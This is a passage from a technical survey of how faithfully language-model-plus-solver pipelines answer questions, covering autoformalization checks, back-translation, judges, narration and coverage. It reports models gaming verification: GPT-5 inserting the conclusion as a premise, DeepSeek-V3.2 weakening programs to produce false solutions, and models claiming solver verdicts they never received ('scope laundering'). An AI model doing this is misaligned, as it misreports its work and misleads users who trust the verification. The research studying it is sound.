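- **Directed.** The prompt told the model to prove a particular answer. The researchers ran each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false".
- **Nudged.** The prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and it left out the example in which a model reports failure.

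Lean accepted 87 to 99 per cent of the one-pass outputs, and the researchers found little gaming. With the baseline prompt, the models answered "uncertain" on 27 to 43 per cent of the problems. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. With the other two prompts, they usually reported failure when they could not prove the required answer.

The directed and nudged prompts also provide a direct test, because a model that proves both "true" and "false" for the same problem must have used different formalizations, unless the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, models proved both for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Eight FOLIO problems were faulty. In one group, for instance, the premises state both that James works in the lab and that he does not. Excluding these eight problems reduced the count to between 0 and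 4.

The researchers then had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the formalizations behind 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs, and it classified 95 as faithful. Pressure seems to have had some effect, since the judge found 17 of 49 formalizations unfaithful with the nudged prompt, compared with 12 of 75 with the other two prompts.

The 95 "faithful" cases are weaker evidence against gaming than they appear. A valid proof from faithful premises cannot reach a wrong conclusion, so in each case either the dataset's answer was wrong or debatable, the model reported something other than what it had proved, or the judge missed an error. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six errors it had missed. In another problem, which asked about "a design by Max", DeepSeek-R1 formalized the phrase as a design that Max adores, and the judge accepted it. The researchers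 also examined only a sample of the correct answers. They conclude, with suitable caution, that they found no evidence of systematic gaming and that some unfaithfulness may have escaped detection.

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the premises and the theorem without a proof. A second call then gave the same model this code and told it to add the proof without changing the code. The answers became much less reliable.

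| Model | Dataset | Definite answers correct, one pass | Definite answers correct, two stages | All answers correct, one pass | All answers correct, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | FOLIO | 93.8 | 70.5 | 85.3 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | Multi-LogiEval | 98.2 | 90.9 | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FOLIO | 93.9 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Multi-LogiEval | 96.7 | 82.8 | 70.5 | 65.7 |

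The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs each for the baseline prompt and the two-stage design. Much of the drop on FOLIO came from problems whose right answer was "uncertain". Over three runs, GPT-5 wrongly gave a definite answer to such problems 90 times when working in two stages and 13 times when working in one pass.

GPT-5 often added premises despite being instructed to leave them alone. It did so in 107 cases, of which the researchers excluded two because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, the new premise was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge that the problem did not state, 13 added something with no apparent basis, and 12 created a contradiction. The additions usually appeared in some runs of a problem but not in others, and the runs with additions took more attempts on average than those without (2.06 compared with 1.31). GPT-5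 therefore probably added premises after failing to find a proof from the original ones.

DeepSeek-R1 changed the premises in only two cases, so its drop must have another cause. It mistranslated problems in the first stage, and nothing in the second stage revealed the errors. One FOLIO problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A formalization needs a rule linking winning in a city to winning at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion without the rule, and added the conclusion as a premise. It answered "uncertain" anyway, acknowledging that the added premise was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, although it had noted in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". The proof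 was immediate, the answer was right, and the judge did not notice the mistranslation.

The second stage in this experiment was a language model, not a solver, and it could rewrite what it received. The paper says that it also saw the original question, although the prompt printed in the appendix contains only the code. A fixed solver given the locked premises could not have added any. From GPT-5's translation of the Olympic problem, it would have wrongly answered "uncertain", but a reader could have seen that the linking rule was missing. From DeepSeek-R1's translation, it would have proved the conclusion, just as the model did. A fixed solver therefore prevents premises from being invented during the proof but does not correct a bad translation.

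A builder who needs a language model to find proofs can still keep the premises fixed. Kim and colleagues detected GPT-5's additions with a simple program that compared the premises before and after the second stage, and a pipeline could use such a program to reject any proof whose premises had changed. Errors in the first stage are harder to prevent. Some of the prompts in *Prove What You Can* (2026) tell the translating model to write only the formalization and not to say whether the statement is true, but the model may still work out the answer and choose a translation that leads to it.

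### Translating back and formalizing twice

The most direct way to check a translation is back-translation, in which a second model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language and a third compares the result with the original question. This would probably catch the error in the program that counts pens, because a description of it would mention pens instead of change.

Back-translation works badly when a faulty formal statement reads like the correct one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example from a set of university-level theorems that language models translated into Lean. The theorem concludes that a certain set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The Lean version also mentions products and inverses, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero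 matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A back-translation would probably be very close to the original theorem.

Singh and colleagues measured how well several checks separate correct formalizations from faulty ones that return the same verdict. Their score is the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen correct formalization above a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 488 translations, 184 of them faulty, back-translation scored 0.578.

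Another approach is to formalize the question more than once and have a solver compare the results. Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other, so the solver has to check both directions. "Every dog is calm" implies "every trained dog is calm", so checking only that direction would find no difference. In the other direction, the solver finds a counterexample, an untrained dog that is not calm.

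*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) combines this test with back-translation. A model formalizes a rule, translates the formal version back into English, and formalizes that translation without seeing the original. The solver Z3 then tests whether the two formalizations are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested this procedure on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed before any repair, and between 79 and 86 per cent passed with the full repair procedure.

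One of the researchers then compared 25 of Claude's formalizations with the original rules, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had a detail wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that passing is a good sign of faithfulness, while failing is much weaker evidence of an error. In the false alarms, the meaning may have been lost in the back-translation or the second formalization, neither of which the user needs. Rules with exceptions were especially difficult, because the back-translation sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule and the second formalization then reversed its meaning.

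The check also misses errors that occur in both formalizations. If the first omits a condition, the English version and the second formalization will omit it too, so the two formalizations will agree even though both are wrong. The researchers used a separate language model to compare each rule with its back-translation, which it classified as unrelated to the original or in contradiction with it for about 16 per cent of the rules that passed. They warn that this model is unreliable on legal text, so the true rate of error could be higher or lower.

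Formalizing the original question several times avoids copying an omission from one version to the next. In the main benchmark of Singh and colleagues, with 950 translations, a vote among five samples scored 0.863, well above back-translation's score on the smaller set. But samples from the same model can share a misreading, and their agreement then makes a wrong formalization look trustworthy. Correct formalizations can also fail the test, since two of them may differ in their names, structure or level of abstraction (*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, 2025). If one version uses a single predicate TrainedDog and the other uses Trained and Dog, a solver cannot compare them until someone states how the names are related.

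This kind of comparison also depends on the formal language. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) used a solver to prove that some formulas were equivalent, but the researchers knew of no way to prove this for Python functions, so they tested the Python programs on sample inputs.

### Rewording the question and changing an input

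A builder can also reword the question without changing its meaning and see whether the formalization changes. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each paraphrased mathematical statements, and each then formalized both sets of paraphrases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reports that rewording changed the scores of every model it tested. On a set of competition problems, between 17.2 and 22.5 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's formalizations were fully correct, depending on the style of the text.

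A change in the result may come from code that fails to compile rather than from a different interpretation of the question. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested seven models with a fixed set of rewordings and traced most of the sensitivity to compilation failures. A builder should therefore separate the versions that fail to run from those that run and disagree, since only the second group suggests a difference in meaning. Stable results don't prove that a formalization is right, because a model that leaves out the word "trained" in every version of the sentence about dogs will still pass this check.

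The remaining check tests the program instead of the translation process. Someone changes an input inside the program and sees whether the output changes as it should. In the pen question, Maya's correct change would be $22 if she paid $30 instead of $20, and $10 if she bought 15 pens instead of 12. The table shows what four programs would print: the three from the last section and one that calculates the amount spent as the number of pens minus 4.

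| Program | Original question | Pays $30 | Buys 15 pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates packs, cost and change | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| Contains only the answer 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Prints the number of pens | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Calculates the cost as pens minus 4 | 12 | 22 | 9 |

Changing the payment reveals the errors in the second and third programs, which never use it. The fourth program passes this test because 12 minus 4 happens to equal the correct cost, 8. Its error appears only when the number of pens changes, so a tester has to vary every input that matters.

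The builder must make the change in the program, not in the question. A language model given the question with $30 in it could work out the new answer itself and write a program that contains only the number 22. Every output would then be right, although no program would have calculated anything. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) describes a version that changes both the formal code and the question and has two models compare the solutions. This can reveal a mismatch, but not whether the code or the new translation is at fault.

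Checking an output also requires the right answer for the new input. Anyone can work that out for Maya's change, but people often use a solver because they can't work out the answer themselves. A weaker test checks only whether the output changes, which would still expose a program that contains only the answer. For logic problems, a builder can examine what follows from a formalization. For example, "Every dog is calm" implies that an untrained dog is calm, which the user never said. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) applies this idea to mathematical statements.

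### Trained judges and human readers

A language model can also learn to judge formalizations directly. Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to say whether a formalization of a question was correct, and used the relative probability of "yes" as the score. For each training example, Z3 checked whether the formalization was equivalent to a reference version. Some of the faulty examples were real mistakes by language models, and others were small deliberate changes to the reference, such as reversing a comparison. The researchers kept a deliberate change only if the verdict stayed the same.

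On the 950 translations, this judge scored 0.961, compared with 0.863 for the vote among five samples. A check that used only the solver's verdict necessarily scored 0.500, because the faulty formalizations had the same verdicts as the references. Some of the questions also appeared in the training data, but the judge scored 0.955 on the others. It needs a reference only for training, so it can check new questions. However, it is a learned model and can be wrong, and its standard of correctness is agreement with one reference, which may be incomplete.

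Zhang and colleagues translated 227 textbook theorems into Lean and accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models graded it at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The error messages thus led to many more accepted translations, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges' test from 9 to 76.

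Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked without tools and produced translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the theorems. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these compiled translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 and found translation errors in only four, attributing most of the other rejections to errors by the judge. The review was not fully independent, because Opus assessed its own translations, and nobody checked the translations that the judge had accepted. In nine cases, though, the judge had graded two translations differently and Lean proved them equivalent.

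A judge with a constant error rate would produce this pattern. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 out of every 100 translations are bad, it rejects 27 of them and 7 good ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 1 in 100 is bad, it rejects about 0.9 bad translations and 9.9 good ones, so only 8 per cent are correct.

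Human readers disagree as well. Three reviewers gave the matrix theorem 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On a sample of 59 translations from another system, pairs of reviewers agreed 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Judging is hard partly because a formalization can be right in one context and wrong in another. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore link each phrase of the original to a phrase of the formal version and judge each link under stated assumptions. Their benchmark contains 460 statements with 4,982 such links. Checking each link shows where the translation went wrong, which a single grade for the whole statement does not.

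### From the verdict to the sentence the user reads

A solver's output is often unsuitable to show users directly. To find out whether Rex must be calm, a system can have the solver check whether the premises could all be true while "Rex is calm" is false. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such situation exists, so Rex must be calm. If it returns "satisfiable", the premises do not establish that he is. A user who doesn't know this convention could easily read "unsatisfiable" as "no". Many systems therefore pass the verdict to a language model, which writes the reply in a step called narration.

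Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, model the whole process as a sequence. A language model turns a question q into a formula φ. The solver returns a verdict v and a certificate c, which a separate program can check. A language model then writes the answer a from the question, the formula and the verdict:

q → φ → (v, c) → v → a

A solver can certify a "satisfiable" verdict with a set of values that makes the formula φ true, and an "unsatisfiable" verdict with a proof that no such values exist. Either certificate establishes that the verdict v is right for φ. No comparable certificate shows that the answer a matches v, so the system can tell the user the opposite of a verified verdict.

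Huang and Deng tested narration with five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Under ordinary conditions, four of them always reported the verdict correctly. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reported the opposite in 4 of 240 cases. When other text in the model's input contradicted the verdict, all five sometimes gave the user the wrong conclusion. Warning the models about such text reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Larger models might make fewer errors, but the experiment did not include any, and even a very low error rate would not guarantee a correct report.

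In some of the wrong answers, the model stated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compares only the reported verdict with v would miss these. A monitor that checks only whether the reply is consistent with itself would miss a reply that misstates the verdict and then draws the matching conclusion. Let ρ be the fixed rule that converts a verdict into an answer, so that ρ(unsatisfiable) is "yes" in the example about Rex. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor catches every wrong conclusion, without false alarms, only if it compares the conclusion with ρ(v).

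Any system that can calculate ρ(v) for this comparison can print it instead. A few lines of code would map "unsatisfiable" to "Yes, this follows from what you said" and show that sentence to the user. The answer then depends only on the verdict, and the narration gap disappears. This remedy assumes that the rule ρ is correct, since swapping the two verdicts would reverse every answer, but a programmer can check a rule with two cases by reading it. The remedy also works for numbers. Where Faithful Chain-of-Thought has a language model choose the multiple-choice option closest to the solver's result, a line of code could pick the nearest number.

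Printing the verdict is harder when the result is long or technical. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that summarizes access policies, the rules for who may use which files or services. An exact method derives a formal pattern of the requests that a policy allows. This pattern can be hard to read, so a language model writes a simpler version. The tool measures how closely the two patterns agree and shows the simpler one if the agreement is high enough, or the exact one if not. The user sets the required level of agreement, and if the two patterns don't agree completely, the summary may be slightly wrong.

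### Why a chatbot that runs code is different

Many chatbots can write a program, run it and use the output in their reply. This resembles a solver pipeline, and the interpreter's result is just as reliable. The difference is that the language model writes the final answer after seeing everything in the conversation. In a strict pipeline, the answer is y = g(e), where e is the program and g is the interpreter. In the chatbot, it is

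y = N(x, e, g(e))

where N is the language model and x is the user's question, along with the rest of the conversation. Unlike in a strict pipeline, two questions that lead to the same program can get different answers, because N still has access to x.

The program in such a conversation may therefore have determined the answer or had no effect on it. The model could calculate $12 with a program and still tell Maya her change is $14 because it relied on its own arithmetic. It could also have chosen its answer before running the program. Huang and Deng found that one reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, tried to solve the problem again when it only had to report a verified verdict, and often ran out of time. They conclude that the narration gap applies generally to systems in which a model paraphrases a tool's result.

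This freedom can help catch errors. If a chatbot's program outputs that Maya bought −3 packs of pens, the chatbot can notice that this is impossible and correct the program, while a strict pipeline would print the result. But a user who reads the program cannot tell whether the model relied on it.

A builder can let the model write and run any number of programs and still keep the guarantee, as long as one final program produces the answer and the system prints its output directly. The system must also show the user that program and never fall back to the model's own answer. The model can add comments beside the output if the system clearly labels them as comments.

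## What the solver design costs in accuracy and range

In the 2023 experiments, handing the calculation or deduction to a solver was usually more accurate than chain-of-thought. Language models have since become much better at reasoning in words, so a solver pipeline may now be less accurate than chain-of-thought, as well as unable to handle questions it cannot express formally. The size of the loss depends mainly on how long the reasoning is, how well the model writes the formal language and how much the question leaves unstated.

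### Short and long deductions

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026, in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*) compares models reasoning in words with models translating the same logic problems for a solver, with one attempt per problem under each method. In two of the three benchmarks, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from short facts and rules in up to five steps. In the third, LogicalDeduction, it must work out the order of several objects.

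With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5, the solver and plain reasoning both scored between 96 and 100 per cent on every benchmark. The solver's average advantage ranged from −0.25 to 0.63 percentage points. With all four models, it scored slightly higher than plain reasoning on ProofWriter and slightly lower on LogicalDeduction. Only the solver prompt contained worked examples. When the researchers also gave GPT-5 examples for plain reasoning, it scored 99.6 per cent on ProofWriter, compared with 98.7 for the solver.

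The researchers then generated problems that needed up to 17 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps needed | Reasoning in words | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

On problems of up to five steps, the solver pipeline and reasoning in words are practically equal. Beyond that, the solver pipeline's advantage grows to 14 points, although its score also falls. The solver can carry out a long deduction reliably, but the model has more sentences to translate and may, for example, give one property two names. One such mistake can make the solver return "uncertain". On the longest problems, the solver pipeline was right 98 per cent of the time when "uncertain" was the correct answer, but only 58 per cent of the time when the statement was true and 56 per cent when it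 was false. Reasoning in words had the same weakness to a greater degree (94, 43 and 29 per cent).

These problems probably favour the solver. The generator began with formal logic and turned it into simple English, so every problem had an exact translation back into logic. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke therefore regard the solver's advantage as an upper bound. The five-step boundary is also specific to the models they tested, and later models may reason reliably over longer chains.

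A model that reasons well does not necessarily translate problems into logic well. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8 per cent on ProofWriter when it reasoned in words but 45.0 per cent with the solver, where guessing would score about 33. Qwen3-32B improved with the solver, from 90.2 to 95.0 per cent. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 kept trying to solve the problems in ordinary language despite instructions to write logic, and the solver could run almost nothing they produced.

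### Puzzles, rosters and exam questions

Solvers have a clearer advantage when a problem requires a search through many combinations. Solving a zebra puzzle means working out which person, pet, drink and so on belongs to each house in a row. With six houses and six features, there are 720⁶ possible arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) compared GPT-4o's reasoning in words on hard zebra puzzles with Python programs that state the clues and leave the search to a constraint library. The programs raised accuracy from 8.9 to 62.1 per cent when the model was given a worked example of such a program, but only to 26.5 per cent without one. On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, reasoning in words was better, at 94.6 per cent against 87.7 for the best program-based method.

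GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can handle many search problems without a solver. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested the open model Gemma 4 31B on 77 problems of seven kinds, such as colouring maps, seating guests and drawing up duty rosters. Chain-of-thought got 98.7 per cent right. The solver pipeline got 84.4 per cent on the first attempt and 89.6 per cent after the model revised its programs. All 12 of the pipeline's initial failures were rosters, and it made no mistakes on the other six kinds of problem. Rosters need counting rules, such as a minimum number of workers each day and a maximum number of shifts per worker, and the model could not write these reliably.

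Sarkar concludes that the solver is valuable for its certificates and because it never invents a solution to an impossible problem, but the second claim is true only of Gemma, not of DeepSeek-V3.2, the other model in the study. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program for an impossible problem and learned only that the solver had found no solution, it tended to weaken the program until the solver found one. The pipeline returned false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems. One of these problems required colouring four regions that all bordered each other with three colours, and the returned map gave two neighbours the same colour. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented no solutions when it answered directly.

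Better feedback prevented most of these errors. Sarkar's method gives the model a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that conflict but would be consistent if any one were removed. The model can then check whether it mistranslated one of them or the problem is impossible. With this feedback, the pipeline invented a solution to only one of the 14 problems.

Translating a question many times can also improve accuracy. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write up to 20 programs for a multiple-choice question, discards any for which the solver finds no correct option or more than one, and chooses an answer by vote among the rest. On AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission questions, discarding faulty programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1 to 78.4 per cent. Newer models gained less. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 83.0 per cent with chain-of-thought to 93.8 with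 ten programs per question, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7 per cent with chain-of-thought and 95.4 with programs. The method also relies on each exam question having exactly one right option, and users' questions usually can't be checked this way.

### What a contract implies

Unlike logic puzzles, contracts leave out some of what the solver needs. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of a set of clauses from real non-disclosure agreements with a statement about the parties' rights or duties. The system has to say whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

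The original labels reflected how people ordinarily read contracts, so the researchers relabeled examples by strict logic. A clause P entails a statement H only if P and ¬H cannot both be true, and contradicts it only if P and H cannot both be true. Relabeling moved 89 examples to "neutral" and 18 out of it. They then added variants that explicitly state a missing assumption, which brought the dataset to 610 examples.

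They compared four methods. In two, the model answered directly, from either a short or a more detailed prompt. In the third, the model translated the texts into logic and was supposed to run the solver, but gave the verdict itself. In the fourth, the solver Z3 ran on the translation. The table's figures are percentages, and always answering "neutral" would score 48.

| Model | Direct answer, short prompt | Direct answer, detailed prompt | Logic, model's verdict | Logic, Z3's verdict | No usable program |
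|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

For every model, Z3's verdicts were 5 to 21 points less accurate than the model's own verdicts on the logic. Some of this gap comes from counting programs that never ran as wrong. Among the programs that did run, Z3's verdicts were correct about 59 per cent of the time for DeepSeek and 64 per cent for GPT-OSS, which is close to those models' own scores on the full set. Small differences mean little because the paper's tables are not fully consistent. Llama's accuracy with Z3 is 42.1 per cent in one table and 36.8 in another.

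The rest of the gap comes from errors in opposite directions. When the models answered directly from the short prompt, they labelled a neutral statement entailed in 12 to 30 per cent of all examples, compared with 1 to 13 per cent with Z3. But Z3 labelled an entailed statement neutral in 5 to 27 per cent of examples, compared with 1 to 10 per cent for the direct answers.

One pair from the dataset illustrates why. The clause says that the recipient shall use the information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement says that the recipient shall not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. In logic, with u standing for any use of the information, these become

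clause: ∀u (Use(u) → DisclosedPurpose(u))

statement: ∀u (Use(u) → StatedPurpose(u))

The statement does not follow from the clause. The parties might have agreed over lunch that the information was for a joint product that the agreement never mentions. Using it for that product would comply with the clause but violate the statement, so a solver returns "neutral". The statement follows only if we add a bridging premise, ∀u (DisclosedPurpose(u) → StatedPurpose(u)), meaning that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A language model that reads the two texts can easily assume this without mentioning it.

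In this example the assumption leads to the wrong label, because the labels follow strict logic. Assumptions improve a model's score when the annotators considered the missing link too obvious to count as a gap. If a translation uses one predicate for "disclose" and another for "reveal", Z3 treats them as unrelated, but a model that treats them as synonyms will get the label right. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues attribute the models' higher accuracy to unstated assumptions, which probably explain part of it, along with the failed programs.

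For Claude, Qwen and Llama, the most accurate method was the one in which the model gave its own verdict on the logic. This method is not faithful by construction. The prompt told the model to classify by running the solver, but the model often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" when Z3, run on the same logic, returned "neutral". The researchers call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen after excluding invalid inputs. A user who saw the formulas beside such a verdict would wrongly conclude that it followed from them.

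### Which answer is right

Whether "neutral" or "entailed" is the right answer depends on what the user wants to know. In the example above, a company checking whether the clause's wording alone protects it should get "neutral", because the other party could exploit the gap in the wording. Someone who wants to know how the parties probably understood the clause may be better served by the ordinary reading, and "neutral" doesn't answer their question.

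Even people find the boundary between "entailment" and "neutral" unclear. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between these two. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The statement that this may include spoken information is labelled neutral in the dataset, though many readers would object that speaking is obviously a way of disclosing something.

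Z3's verdicts can also rest on assumptions absent from the text, because the prompt told the model to write out the assumptions usual in contracts. One translation of a clause requiring a party to return all materials on request added permissions and obligations that the clause does not contain. But these additions are in the program, where a lawyer can find and reject them.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues propose that when Z3 returns "neutral", the system should look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and ask a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example, it would ask whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the lawyer could check by reading one section of the contract. They have not built this feature, but it would suit users better than either a bare "neutral" or a confident "yes".

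### Coverage and what happens to the rest

Coverage is the share of questions for which a pipeline produces a program that runs. Ni and colleagues also require at least one program to pass the check for exactly one correct option. If a question is still not covered after any retries, a system can decline to answer, guess at random or fall back on the language model's own reasoning. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke had their system guess, so GPT-5-nano's 45.0 per cent on ProofWriter includes correct guesses that no program supports.

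Ni and colleagues report results on AR-LSAT with and without a fallback to chain-of-thought. The last column of the table is calculated from the others. CLOVER translates sentences in parts and uses a solver to check the translation.

| System | Coverage | Accuracy when a program runs | Correct, no fallback | Correct, with fallback | Accuracy of fallback answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM (GPT-4) | 32.6 | 60.0 | 19.6 | 43.0 | 35 |
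| CLOVER (GPT-4o) | 59.7 | 78.3 | 46.8 | 62.8 | 40 |
| Draft-and-Prune (GPT-4o) | 89.6 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 46 |

CLOVER is right 62.8 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy is 78 per cent when a program produces the answer and about 40 per cent when it uses the fallback. A quarter of its correct answers come from the fallback.

As with Logic-LM, the faithfulness guarantee covers only the answers that a program produced, so overall accuracy mixes guaranteed and unguaranteed answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and its programs run on 850 of them. If the programs are right 90 per cent of the time and the model's own reasoning is right on 60 per cent of the other 150 questions, overall accuracy is 85.5 per cent, but the guarantee doesn't cover those 150 answers.

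| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Did a program produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program ran | 850 | 765 | 90% | Yes |
| Fallback | 150 | 90 | 60% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 855 | 85.5% | For 85% of questions |

If a builder reports only the 85.5 per cent, users will trust the fallback answers too much and the program's answers slightly too little. The combined figure can also improve for reasons unrelated to the solver. A better language model that got 90 per cent of the fallback questions right would raise it to 90 per cent without any more programs running. A builder should therefore report coverage, accuracy with a program and accuracy without one separately.

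Eighty-five of the 850 answers from programs are wrong, but the user has the program that produced each error. If the system declined to answer the other 150 questions, it would avoid 60 wrong answers and lose 90 right ones.

A system that declines when it cannot certify an answer can leave most questions unanswered. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested such a system on mathematical problems. The system certified 58 of 400 attempts (14.5 per cent) with one formalizing model and 90 of 300 (30 per cent) with another. The questions that a system declines also tend to be harder than the rest. In *Theoria* (2026), where a pipeline tries to certify answers that a language model has already given, the model was right on 92.4 per cent of the 105 certified problems and 72.5 per cent of the 80 declined ones. Accuracy on covered questions therefore overstates how accurate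 a solver pipeline would be if it also covered the rest.

### Questions that resist formalization

The model fails to turn some questions into programs because it makes errors in the formal language, and better models make fewer of these errors. Other questions do not contain enough information for any program to solve them. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) accordingly limits its claims for solvers to problems whose relevant constraints can be stated explicitly.

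The most frequent obstacle is the need for common-sense knowledge. He and Wang tested GPT-4o on EntailmentBank, where a system has to combine known facts into a conclusion. Accuracy was 81.8 per cent when the model reasoned in words and 27.4 per cent when it wrote programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. The true gap may be smaller, because the model had no worked example for the Prolog version, and such examples helped considerably on other tasks. But He and Wang also point to a lasting difficulty, because people leave out rules that everyone knows and a program needs all of them.

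Vague terms cause a different problem. One clause in the contract study requires the recipient to "promptly" return documents. If the recipient returned them after 20 days, a solver cannot determine whether this broke the agreement until someone defines "promptly". A model might set a limit of 14 days, and the solver would then prove a breach. With a limit of 30 days, it would prove that there was no breach. Both proofs would be valid, but the model's choice of limit would determine the answer.

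When evidence conflicts, the model may have to settle the question by leaving some of it out. Suppose one witness says a shop was open and another says it was closed. If the program states both as facts, the premises contradict each other and the verdict is useless. If it includes only one, the model has in effect chosen between the witnesses. A program could instead record what each witness said, but it would then need a rule for weighing their testimony, which usually involves probabilities. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke excluded probabilistic reasoning from their comparison, along with reasoning about time, necessity and possibility. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) chooses among four types of solver for each problem, but acknowledges that these do not cover every kind of formal reasoning.

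In all these cases, the model can supply what is missing, as it did with the densities of pears and water in Faithful Chain-of-Thought. The pipeline can then answer more questions, but its answers are only as reliable as the facts and definitions the model added. The program is still a faithful explanation, since changing 14 days to 30 changes the verdict. To make the explanation useful, a builder can have the system mark each premise as quoted from the user's text or supplied by the model, and check the quotations with a simple text search. The user would then see that "promptly" came from the clause and the 14 days came from the model.

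## Tasks that have neither a quotable passage nor a program

Some questions suit neither a selector nor a solver. One question in a common-sense benchmark is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the answer choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No words in the question justify "have fun", and a program could reach that answer only if the model supplied the common-sense rule. Researchers have therefore used other outputs for the first stage: its own sentences, answers to sub-questions, scores on named concepts, lists of conditions or networks of statements. How much of the faithfulness guarantee remains depends on what else the answering component receives.

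### Explanations in ordinary language

The simplest change is to have the first stage write a sentence instead of extracting a passage. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) built such a pipeline from two copies of T5, a 220-million-parameter language model. They trained one copy to imitate human-written explanations and the other to answer from the explanation alone. They used E-SNLI, a set of natural language inference problems with the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", and two versions of CoS-E, which contains the hamburger question. For CoS-E, the answering model also received the answer options, but not the question.

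The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The joint model is a single copy of T5 that reads the question and writes an answer followed by an explanation.

| Method | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Question only, no explanation | 91.0 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
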